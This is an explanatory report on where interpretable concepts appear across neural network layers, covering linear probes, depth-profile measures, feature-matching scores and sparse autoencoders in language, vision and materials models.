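# Where interpretable concepts appear across the layers of neural networks, and why the first and last layers often score lower

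## Layers, concepts and the scores that compare them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or the structure of a crystal, into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Engineers choose the overall structure of this computation, but training determines the details, so even the people who built a network usually cannot say what its internal numbers represent. Interpretability research tries to find out. A common approach is to pick a concept people already have a name for, measure how well each layer's numbers predict it, and compare the layers.

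In this report, a concept is a property that people can name and label, such as a part of speech, a dog's ear or the band gap of a crystal (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current). Barez, Wu and colleagues (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026) use the word more broadly for any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and they point out that a network may contain units that nobody has a word for. Scores based on human labels miss these units, so a layer that scores low on every labelled concept may still contain a lot of structure.

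### What a layer holds

A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, which is a list of numbers that can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. What the vector describes depends on the kind of network.

ResNet-50 is an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into classes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used a copy whose early layers produce a 28 by 28 grid with 256 numbers, called activations, at each position, or about 200,000 per photograph. By the last layers, the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7, with 2,048 activations at each position. A final step turns these into one probability per class.

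A transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, keeps a separate vector for every token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The vector starts out as an embedding, which the model looks up in a table and which depends on the token alone, whatever the rest of the sentence says. Each layer then adds the output of two components. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP works on each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

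$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 writes into it stays there until some later layer cancels it. A score for "layer 10" of a transformer therefore normally describes everything that ten layers have written, plus the embedding. To see what layer 10 itself contributed, a researcher has to record the attention or MLP output before it joins the stream.

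Crystals need a different input format, because atoms have no reading order. Xie and Grossman (2018), in *Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn a crystal into a graph whose nodes are the atoms of its repeating unit and whose edges are the connections between them. A graph neural network then updates every atom's vector from its neighbours, a scheme called message passing. Reiser, Neubert and colleagues (2022), in *Graph neural networks for materials science and chemistry*, describe one round of it in two steps, which in simplified notation are

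$$m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M(h_i, h_j, e_{ij}), \qquad h_i^{\mathrm{new}} = U(h_i, m_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of atom $i$ before the round, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours and $e_{ij}$ describes the edge between $i$ and $j$. The function $M$ computes the messages, whose sum is $m_i$, and the function $U$ computes the atom's new vector. Both are usually small neural networks, and each round can have its own $M$ and $U$. After one round an atom's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after $K$ rounds it can reflect atoms up to $K$ connections away. Some designs also update vectors for things other than atoms. *Graph Networks as a Universal Machine Learning Framework for Molecules and Crystals* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2018) introduced MEGNet, in which each layer updates the bonds first, then the atoms, then one vector for the whole material. "The activations of layer 2" could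 therefore mean the vectors for the bonds, the atoms or the whole material.

In all of these networks, a layer holds many vectors per input, one for each image position, token or atom. But many concepts belong to the whole input, and the models that predict them need a list of fixed length, so a step called the readout, or pooling, turns the many vectors into one. For crystals, the result must not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed or on the size of the repeating unit chosen to describe the crystal. An average meets both conditions, whereas a sum grows with the size of the unit. For text, *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares several readouts: the average over all tokens, the vector of the last token alone, and the vector of a special marker that some models place at the start of a text to represent the whole. Every readout loses some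 information. For example, if half the atoms in a crystal have an activation of +1 in some unit and the other half have −1, the average is 0, the same as if every atom had 0.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes $f$ for the network, $f_\ell(x)$ for what layer $\ell$ produces on input $x$, and $g$ for the probe, which maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a predicted label $\hat z$. The linear probe of Alain and Bengio has the form

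$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the layer's vector after any pooling. Each possible label gets a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept this amounts to a flat boundary through the activation space, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. For a numerical concept such as a band gap, the weighted sum is itself the prediction, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

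Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which can measure many places at once without changing what they measure. Probing works in much the same way in every field. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) uses it to study whether one word in a pair has the same meaning as the other, has the opposite meaning, is more general, is more specific, or is unrelated.

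1. Freeze the network, so that its weights stay as training left them. Otherwise, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, it could rearrange its layers to suit the probe.
2. Collect labelled examples. Diera and Scherp take 1,000 word pairs of each kind from WordNet, a lexical database, and put each pair into three neutral sentences, which gives 15,000 examples. They hold a fifth of the pairs back for testing and let no word appear on both sides of the split, since a probe could otherwise score well by memorising words.
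3. Run every sentence through the network, record the activations at layer $\ell$ and average them over the tokens.
4. Fit $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on the training examples.
5. Score the probe on the examples it has not seen.
6. Go to the next layer and start again from step 3 with a new probe.

Because of step 6, comparing layers means comparing separately fitted probes. Two layers with the same score may represent the concept along quite different directions in their activation spaces, so a probe fitted on one layer could fail completely on the other.

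A probe can also be nonlinear. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, probe networks that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. They use both linear models and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can capture thresholds and curves that a weighted sum cannot. They call a property decodable if a trained probe predicts it from the activations. Decodability therefore depends on the kind of probe, and a property may be decodable from a layer with trees but not with a linear model.

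A probe can decode a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept. Belinkov observes that once the researcher has recorded the activations, the experiment no longer involves the network's own task, so the probe's score doesn't depend on whether the network's answer would change without the concept. A network that sorts animals by species might carry the brightness of the photograph through all its layers with no effect on the species it reports. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the activations. It also warns that vectors with very many entries contain many accidental correlations that a probe can use. This is one reason for control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels.

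### Matching one feature to one property

A probe can draw on a whole layer, whereas a feature-to-property match concerns only one feature, which is a single unit or direction in the activation space that may represent one thing. Some researchers use the layer's own units as features, while others first construct new ones with another method, such as a sparse autoencoder or a self-organizing map. Matching then predicts the feature's activity from known properties, the reverse of a probe's prediction. d’Aquin and Klochko (2025) do this with shallow decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the properties. The fitting procedure selects the properties and cut-off values that work best, producing a rule that a person can read. An invented example is "active when the material contains oxygen and has a density below 4 grams per cubic centimetre".

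A layer can score well with a linear probe but badly when individual units are matched to concepts. Suppose a concept is present exactly when unit A is more active than unit B. A linear probe that gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1 detects the concept without error, while A and B may each be poor guides on their own. This is a realistic concern in transformers. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the entire residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The best achievable linear probe would score the same after the rotation, but the matches for individual units could change completely. Probing also gives one score per layer, whereas matching gives one per feature, so researchers must choose whether to average the feature scores or count those above a threshold before plotting the results against depth.

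### The depth profile

A depth profile plots a score against layer position, and the peak layer is the one with the highest score. Because networks have different numbers of layers (Diera and Scherp's smallest model has 6 and their largest 32), researchers usually convert positions to relative depth, which reaches 1 at the last layer. Diera and Scherp number the $L$ layers from 0 and divide by $L-1$, while Batra and colleagues number them from 1 and divide by $L$. The fourth layer of five is therefore at 0.75 by the first rule and 0.80 by the second. This difference matters more in a crystal network with a handful of layers than in a language model with many.

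The peak uses only the single best layer. To describe where the scores lie as a whole, Diera and Scherp also compute a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} a_\ell},$$

where $a_\ell$ is the probe's test accuracy at layer $\ell$. Take an invented five-layer profile for a yes-or-no concept, with guessing at 0.50.

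| Layer $\ell$ | Relative depth | Accuracy $a_\ell$ | $\ell \times a_\ell$ | Accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | 3.50 | 7.25 | 1.00 |

The peak layer is 3, at a relative depth of 0.75. The centre of mass is 7.25 / 3.50 ≈ 2.07, a relative depth of 0.52, which is almost the exact middle of the network. This is largely because guessing alone scores about 0.50 at every layer, which pulls the average towards the middle regardless of where the concept appears. Using the last column as weights moves the centre to layer 2.25, or 0.56. Even if the probe did no better than guessing at the first four layers and were perfect at the fifth, the centre of mass with the original weights would be only 0.58. A value near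 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a concept is located in the middle layers.

The peak has the opposite weakness, because a tiny difference in accuracy can move it to another layer. With 100 test examples, the gap between 0.80 and 0.85 in the table is five examples, which could easily be chance. To see how much the peak varies, Diera and Scherp draw new test sets at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recompute the peak each time. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) adds two summaries that depend less on the top of the curve: the onset layer, which is the first to reach an accuracy of 0.6, and the breadth, which is the fraction of layers at or above 0.6. For the invented profile, the onset is layer 1 and the breadth is four fifths.

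Tenney and colleagues use two measures that look similar but capture something different. Their centre of gravity averages the layer numbers using the weights that a single probe learns for blending all the layers, instead of each layer's accuracy. Their expected layer uses a series of probes, each reading the same layers as the previous one plus the next layer up, and averages the layer numbers by how much each added layer improves the score. A probe that can still read layer 3 loses little when layer 4 is worse, so a cumulative curve can keep rising or stay level where a layer-by-layer profile would fall.

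### What a low score can mean

Scores plotted by layer often rise over the first layers and fall again before the output, though not for every network, concept or method. It is hard to tell from the curve alone why the two ends score lower, because a low score has several possible causes. Belinkov documents that researchers have often read a low score as a sign that the information is missing. Tenney and colleagues caution that a pattern may be present even if their probe does not find it.

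Sometimes the concept is absent from a layer. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, and before any message passing, their atom vectors record only the element, not its surroundings. Averaging over atoms gives both materials the same vector, so no probe could tell them apart. The readout can also make it unclear whether a concept is absent. A language model's embedding for "bank" is the same beside a river as in a city, but an average over the whole sentence also includes the embedding for "river", which a probe can use to identify the meaning of "bank" before the model has connected the two words.

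In other cases the information is present in a form that the probe cannot use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion printed as hexadecimal code, which nobody would quickly recognise as a lion. The same can happen within a single unit. If a concept is present whenever the unit's activation is either very high or very low, a linear probe that uses only that unit can set only one cut-off and must miss one of the two groups, while a decision tree can set two.

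The measurement may also treat the layers unequally. For an image task with 1,000 classes, a linear probe on all 200,000 activations of an early ResNet-50 layer would need about 200 million weights. Alain and Bengio therefore average over the grid, which puts the early probes at a disadvantage because they get only 256 numbers per photograph, while the late ones get 2,048. The averaging also removes information about where things are in the picture. In other cases, the last layer can be at a disadvantage. In UMA-S, one of the two networks that Stepurko and Laulainen probe, the final readout supplies vectors for atoms but not for the edges between them. If a profile used both kinds of vector up to that point, its score could drop at the last step because the edge vectors are missing, even if the network's information about the atoms hasn't changed.

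## Probes trained on each layer of language and vision models

Early layer-by-layer results showed no drop in probe accuracy before the output. Alain and Bengio trained a linear probe on each layer of ResNet-50 to predict the same 1,000 classes the network had learned to recognise. The probe's error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last layer. The number of activations per grid position doubles from each of the network's four stages to the next.

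| Activations after averaging over the grid | Error at the stage's first probed layer | Error at its last |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The error falls even within a stage, where every probe receives the same number of activations, so the larger inputs to later probes can't alone explain the trend. In the third stage the error drops from 0.77 to 0.51, whereas the step from 512 to 1,024 activations brought no improvement. Alain and Bengio found an equally smooth trend in Inception v3, another image classifier, where they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations instead of averages.

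They also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so scores can rise over the first layers even when the network has learned nothing. This is why later studies often include an untrained copy of the network as a control.

### Why the training classes favour the last layer

The last step of an image classifier has the same form as a linear probe, and training adjusts every layer so that this step makes fewer mistakes. A probe that predicts the training classes from the last layer therefore repeats that step with newly fitted weights, and it would be surprising if a probe on any other layer did better. Training does not reward earlier layers for separating the classes linearly. Alain and Bengio call the separation that appears there a by-product, and they were surprised by how regularly it grew with depth.

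The same trend appears in other networks whose only task is classification. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six transformers that classify the rows of a table and found that the gap between classes generally widened with depth.

Alain and Bengio point out that probes can be fitted to any set of labels, but their experiments used only the training classes, so the results provide little evidence about other concepts. For example, a network trained to sort photographs by the object in them need not keep information in its last layer about whether the picture was taken at night, unless that helps to identify the object.

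The last layer's advantage may also depend on using a linear probe. Mercier and Santin (2026), in *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, divided two image networks into five blocks each and removed blocks from the top. They classified pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object, by comparing each picture's activations with those of its 100 nearest neighbours in the training set. Accuracy was usually highest with the top one or two blocks removed. Using the last layer reduced accuracy more in the vision transformer, which ends in a linear step, than in the convolutional network VGG-19, which ends in several nonlinear ones. They ran each experiment on the full training set only once, so small differences between neighbouring depths could be due to chance.

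### Networks trained to predict pixels and words

The results changed more clearly with networks that learn without class labels. Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, trained a transformer called iGPT on images flattened into sequences of pixels. Its only task was to predict pixels, yet a linear probe on its activations reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than a conventional network trained with labels. Bitshots' explanatory article *Image GPT* reports that the researchers attached the linear classifier at several depths and got the best result from the middle layer. iGPT's last layers have to produce pixel values, and an object's category is only indirectly useful for that.

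Studies of language models had found something similar in 2019, mainly in BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from it. Batra and colleagues cite work by Liu, Tenney, Voita and their respective co-authors as evidence that linguistic properties are often easiest to read from BERT's middle layers. When Batra and colleagues turn these findings into a formula, however, they put the typical peak four fifths of the way through the network. Tenney, Das and Pavlick also found that parts of speech became available first, then sentence structure, and later the links between expressions that refer to the same person or thing. That order comes from the blending weights and cumulative scores described in the previous section, which can hide a fall in the last layers.

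Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, extended the comparison to larger and more varied language models. They tested the vectors from every layer of models including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba on 32 tasks that involve classifying texts, grouping them or ranking them by relevance. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

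Noise alone would produce some advantage of this kind. Even if all the layers were equally good, the best of thirty noisy scores would usually beat the score of any one layer chosen in advance. That could explain a good part of a 2-point gap, but hardly a 16-point one. The late fall also appears in Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary along the text, so the fall isn't unique to transformers.

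### A survey of 25 text models

By 2025 it was common to say that the middle layers are best. The survey by Batra and colleagues makes that hard to maintain as a general rule. They tested 25 text models with between 66 million and 581 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The models fall into several families:

- encoders such as BERT, where a token's vector can take in the text on both sides of it
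- decoders such as GPT-2, where it can take in only the text before it
- encoder-decoders such as T5, which read one text and write another
- one state-space model, a small version of Mamba

The 13 datasets cover four tasks. Classification means assigning a text to a category, such as a sentiment, a news topic or the purpose of a message to a bank. Pair classification means identifying how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. The other two tasks are rating how similar two sentences are in meaning and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, dataset and readout, the researchers fitted a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe at every layer and averaged the scores over three runs. This gave 617 depth profiles, and the researchers recorded which third of the network contained each profile's peak.

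| Task | Profiles | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in last third | Best layer minus last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% | 5.2 |
| Pair classification | 158 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% | 2.2 |
| Similarity | 82 | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% | 11.1 |
| Multiple choice | 90 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 1.2 |

The last column is the sum of two average gaps that Batra and colleagues report separately. A point is 0.01 of a correlation coefficient for similarity and one percentage point of accuracy for the other tasks.

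Classification profiles peak least often in the middle third of the network, and the peaks at the two ends come largely from different readouts. Half of the profiles, 144 of them, average the vectors of all the tokens, and 61.1% of these peak in the first third. The other 143 use a single token, either the last one or the CLS token, a special marker at the start of the text. By subtraction, 23% of these peak in the first third and 67% in the last. The two halves cover almost exactly the same models, datasets and probes, so changing the readout was enough to move the typical peak from one end of the network to the other. Across all four tasks, 66.8% of profiles based on the CLS token peak in the last third.

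BERT's CLS token has the same embedding in every text, so before the first attention step, a probe can't use it to tell a happy review from an angry one. Its vector becomes informative only as attention adds information from the other tokens, which takes several layers. An average over all the tokens, however, includes words such as "wonderful" and "refund" from the start, which may be enough for a sentiment or banking probe.

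*What are They Thinking?* (2026) compares two ways of probing Llama-3-8B, a decoder. At the embedding layer, a probe on the average of the token vectors was 87% accurate, while a probe on the last token alone was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The averaged probe remained more accurate at most layers, but the gap narrowed with depth. Control experiments are needed to determine how much of the 87% reflects a concept and how much reflects only which words are present. In either case, the first layer may score low only because the researcher probed a single token.

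Although averaging can peak in an early layer, it gave the highest classification accuracy in 97.2% of the matched comparisons, beating the CLS token by 8.3 points on average and the last token by 29.4. But the best readout depends on the task. For similarity, the CLS token beat the last token in about three quarters of comparisons. Among masked-language models (which learn, like BERT, by filling in hidden words), only 3.1% of similarity profiles had a layer in the first third that scored within a point of the best, compared with 60.4% of classification profiles. Topics can often be guessed from a few words, whereas comparing the meanings of two sentences usually takes more processing.

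#### How much the exact peak matters

Many of the profiles are nearly flat around their peak, so the peak's exact position means little. When masked-language encoders classified texts from averaged vectors, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 53.6% of cases, but the first third contained a layer within one point of the best in 87.5% of cases.

The multiple-choice results may not reflect any real pattern of depth. Their peaks divide almost equally among the first, middle and last thirds of the layers, roughly as they would if each peak fell on a random layer, and the best layer beats the last by only 1.2 points. Batra and colleagues suggest instead that these questions depend on the vectors at the end of the text, but the even split doesn't particularly support that explanation.

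In encoders, probe scores do fall in the last layers, but only modestly. More than half of the peaks lie in the last third of the network, but the last layer was the best in only 23.5% of the 383 encoder profiles used to test a method for choosing layers without labels. The best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average, and part of that gap arises because the best layer was chosen after the scores were known.

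Encoder-decoders show a much larger difference of 12.4 points. The most extreme cases are models trained by span corruption, the method used to train T5, in which a model restores removed stretches of text. All 36 of their classification profiles peaked in the first third of the network, whether the probes used the last token or averages. The median position of the peak was 0.08, which is the first layer of a twelve-layer network. On multiple-choice questions, only half of their profiles peaked that early.

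These results are weak grounds for ranking model families by where their profiles peak. The median peak is at a relative depth of 0.17 for encoder-decoders, 0.54 for decoders, 0.73 for encoders and 0.92 for encoders further trained to produce sentence vectors. But Batra and colleagues tested the decoders only on multiple-choice questions, where depth hardly mattered, so the decoder median is little evidence of how decoders represent topics or sentiment. The middle half of the encoder-decoder peaks runs from 0.08 to 0.83, so few individual profiles peak near the median. The 617 profiles are also not fully independent, because the same model and dataset usually appear several times with different probes and readouts.

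### Different concepts at different depths

Each of the survey's tasks mixes many concepts. In studies of one concept at a time, different concepts can also peak at quite different depths in the same model.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) compares seven concepts in GPT-2-XL, a decoder with 48 layers. Each concept has 250 pairs of contrasting texts. The score is the separation between the two groups of last-token vectors, which is related to a probe's accuracy but not identical to it. Negation peaks first, at layer 13, followed by temporal order at 21, certainty and moral valence at 23, sentiment at 24, causation at 25 and credibility at 45. The peaks range from 27% to 94% of the network's depth.

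That order roughly fits the idea that grammatical concepts come before more abstract ones, but credibility is hard to place at a single layer. Its curve peaks at layer 45 and has a smaller hump at layer 9. One model and seven concepts are also too few to establish a general order.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. The reasoning probe distinguishes questions that require several facts from those that require one. For each concept, the paper looks for the layer where the probe's score for positive examples rises most in a single step, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy. For toxicity, this layer was late in both Gemma-2-2B (layer 22 of 26) and Llama-3.2-1B (layer 14 of 16). For truthfulness, it was near the middle in Gemma (layer 14) but near the start in Llama (layer 1).

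These positions need careful interpretation because the score is a dot product between the layer's vector and the probe's direction. The score rises when the vector points more towards the concept, but also when the vector gets longer, which doesn't necessarily make the probe more accurate. The average truthfulness score at layer 1 of the Llama model is also only 0.11, and removing the features that supported only the probe didn't change it, so the steepest step there may be just a small fluctuation. Neither result establishes where truthfulness is located in language models generally.

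Probe accuracy varies much less across layers for semantic relations between words. In all three models that Diera and Scherp probed, antonyms were the easiest of the four relations and synonyms the hardest.

| Model | Synonyms: average over layers | Synonyms: peak | Antonyms: average over layers | Antonyms: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
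| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Across all four relations, the peak is only 0.02 to 0.09 above the average over layers, while model size makes a far larger difference. The peak layer varied across relations and models in no consistent order, and its location was highly uncertain. Diera and Scherp conclude that the signal is spread over the middle layers. Part of their evidence is a centre of mass near 0.5, which is weak support, as the earlier worked example showed.

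On a new sentence pattern, the Llama probes' accuracy averaged over the layers dropped by 0.25, and with only the word pair it dropped by 0.17. Accuracy at the best layer fell much less. So layers that scored almost equally well on familiar sentences differed considerably in how well their probes carried over to new ones. Accuracy also fell by 0.24 to 0.29 when the two words were swapped. For a pair such as "dog" and "beagle", the swap changes the correct label from "more specific" to "more general". The probes had apparently learned something about which words tend to occur in these pairs, as well as the direction of the relation.

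The cause of the pattern across layers is clearer for retrieval, the ability to find a detail far back in a long text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, inserted a fact into a long text and asked about it at the end. They then tested whether a probe could identify the fact from the final token's vector alone. In an ordinary transformer, accuracy grew steadily over the middle layers. They also built hybrid models, in which layers with full attention alternate with layers that use a substitute that needs less computation, such as attention restricted to nearby tokens. In these models, accuracy rose almost only at the full-attention layers in the middle of the network. The layers with the substitute added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

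The early layers score low here because the probe reads the final token's vector, which can't contain a distant fact until some layer brings it there. Full attention is the component best placed to do that. Qiao and colleagues checked this by limiting how far back each kind of layer could reach. Limiting full attention made the models much worse at long texts, while limiting its substitutes made little difference.

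Together, these studies do not reliably show how deep in a network a given concept appears. Sentiment peaks halfway through GPT-2-XL but emerges in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. The studies differ in their models, texts, scores and definitions of a peak. Only comparisons within a single study hold most of these constant, and even there the order of the concepts may differ between models.

### Profiles without a late fall

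In some language models, probe accuracy does not decline in the last layers. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, gave three versions of GPT-2 prompts that involved judging sentiment, adding numbers or answering factual questions, and trained linear probes to tell the three types apart. They averaged over tokens and repeated the experiment with ten splits of the data. In GPT-2, accuracy rose steadily to the last layer. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it rose sharply after the midpoint and came close to 90% in the final layers. In distilgpt2, a compressed version, it peaked around layers 5 and 6 and then levelled off or declined.

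Distilgpt2 has only six transformer layers, so its peak at layers 5 and 6 is at the end of the model, with hardly any room for a later decline, although Raja and Vats describe it as lying in the middle layers. By this reading, all three models do best at or near the output. The evidence is not strong, however. In a separate test of the last layer alone, GPT-2 medium averaged 73%, well short of the nearly 90% in its layer-by-layer profile, and distilgpt2 scored higher than GPT-2, at 67% against 60%. The prompts were also artificial, and an addition problem differs from a film review even in basic vocabulary. Given how well averaged embeddings work in Llama-3-8B, it is odd that the early layers did not already separate the two.

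The survey also covers a larger group of models with late peaks, the sentence encoders. These models learn to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so training directly improves the final vector, much as in ResNet-50. Their median peak is at 0.92, and at least a quarter of their profiles peak at the last layer. But this kind of training doesn't guarantee a late peak. Among encoder-decoders trained in the same way, 91.7% of the averaged classification profiles peaked in the first third, although the median peak moved to 0.83 with the last token as readout.

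The end of a network can therefore be the best or the worst place to probe for the same kind of concept. The training task seems to matter, because the last layer tends to do well when the probe predicts something similar to what the network was trained to output. Skean and colleagues also argue that the training objective matters more than whether the data are text or images. But the 25 models in the survey differ in training objective, architecture, data and size all at once, and Batra and colleagues treat their training labels as descriptions, not causes. To separate these influences, researchers would need networks that differ in only one of them.

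### Reading a concept and using it

A depth profile shows which layers make the concept easy to predict with a given readout and kind of probe. This is useful for building a detector, but someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers also has to find out whether the network uses the information the probe relies on.

Palit and colleagues tested this at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. They traced which features raised the toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the model's next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the toxicity score at 101.8.

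The separation partly results from how the features were grouped, since those that contributed only to the probe by definition have little influence on the next word. Removing the features that contributed to both lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next word in 38% of cases, so the model's output depends on some of the features the probe uses. For truthfulness, at layer 14, even the features that contributed only to the probe affected the next word in a quarter of cases. A probe that works well at some layer can therefore depend on features that affect the output, features that don't, or both, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

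## Matching individual features to known concepts, layer by layer

Besides probing whole layers, researchers match individual features to concepts. The results depend heavily on how they define a match and on where the features come from.

### Comparing image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the best-known early method for image networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used photographs labelled with colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the pixels where the concept appears. A unit in a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 produces one activation per grid position, so researchers can also mark the region of the photograph where the unit is active and compare it with the labelled region.

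1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the unit's activation at every grid position.
2. Find the cut-off that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Stretch each grid to the size of its photograph and mark the region above the cut-off.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the marked and the labelled region by the number in at least one of them, counting over all photographs. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
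5. Give the unit the label of its best-scoring concept, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because step 2 marks only about 0.5% of all pixels and so rules out high scores for large concepts. If sky covers 10% of all pixels, even a unit that is active only on sky can't score above 0.5/10 = 0.05.

Bau and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first layers, while detectors for objects and parts became common by the fifth. This fits the idea that networks build complex concepts out of simple ones, but the list of concepts also favours later layers. It contains eleven colours and several hundred kinds of object, so a layer full of perfect colour detectors could match only eleven different concepts. The method also can't show whether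 scores fall before the output, because it needs a grid and AlexNet's last three layers don't have one.

### Calculating an F1 score

Many later studies use the F1 score, which works for any data with labels. It combines precision, the share of the feature's active positions that have the label, with recall, the share of labelled positions where the feature is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

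Accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for features that match tropical cyclones in GraphCast, a graph neural network that forecasts the weather at points across the globe. For every point inside a cyclone, about 10,000 lie outside. A feature that is never active would be right 99.99% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.

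*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied the score to ESM-2, a transformer trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. ESM-2 learns to predict hidden amino acids, much as BERT learns to predict hidden words. The labels come from Swiss-Prot, a database that records which stretches of a protein form a known domain (a unit with its own structure or function), bind another molecule or have some other known role.

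One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. The test set has 45 of these domains, and the recall Simon and Zou report implies an average length of about 182 amino acids. This gives 90 correct activations, no false ones and 8,190 labelled positions.

- Precision is 90/90 = 1.
- Recall is 90/8,190 ≈ 0.011.
- F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.011 / 1.011 ≈ 0.022.

The feature's F1 is only 0.022, although it is active in every domain and never outside one. Simon and Zou therefore compute recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. This raises recall to 45/45 = 1 and F1 to 1. The adjustment is reasonable, but it raises the scores of features that respond to only a small part of a large labelled region.

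A feature's activity is a number, so the researcher must also decide when it counts as active. Simon and Zou scale each feature's activations to between 0 and 1, try five cut-offs and keep the best. Five cut-offs, 10,240 features and 433 concepts give about 22 million combinations in each layer, and some would score well by chance. They therefore count a match only if its F1 is above 0.5 both on the 25,000 proteins used to select it and on another 25,000.

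When overlap (IoU) and F1 are computed over the same positions, $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04 therefore corresponds to an F1 of 0.08, while an F1 of 0.5 requires an IoU of one third. A "detector" in the image study may be a far weaker match than a "matched feature" in the protein study.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Single units are often poor candidates for a match. Many researchers think that networks represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over several units, an arrangement called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes a layer's activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of feature activations $f_i$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

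$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and $d_i$ is the direction in activation space that belongs to feature $i$. Training adjusts the weights, the constants and the directions to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Training uses no human labels, so researchers match the features to concepts afterwards.

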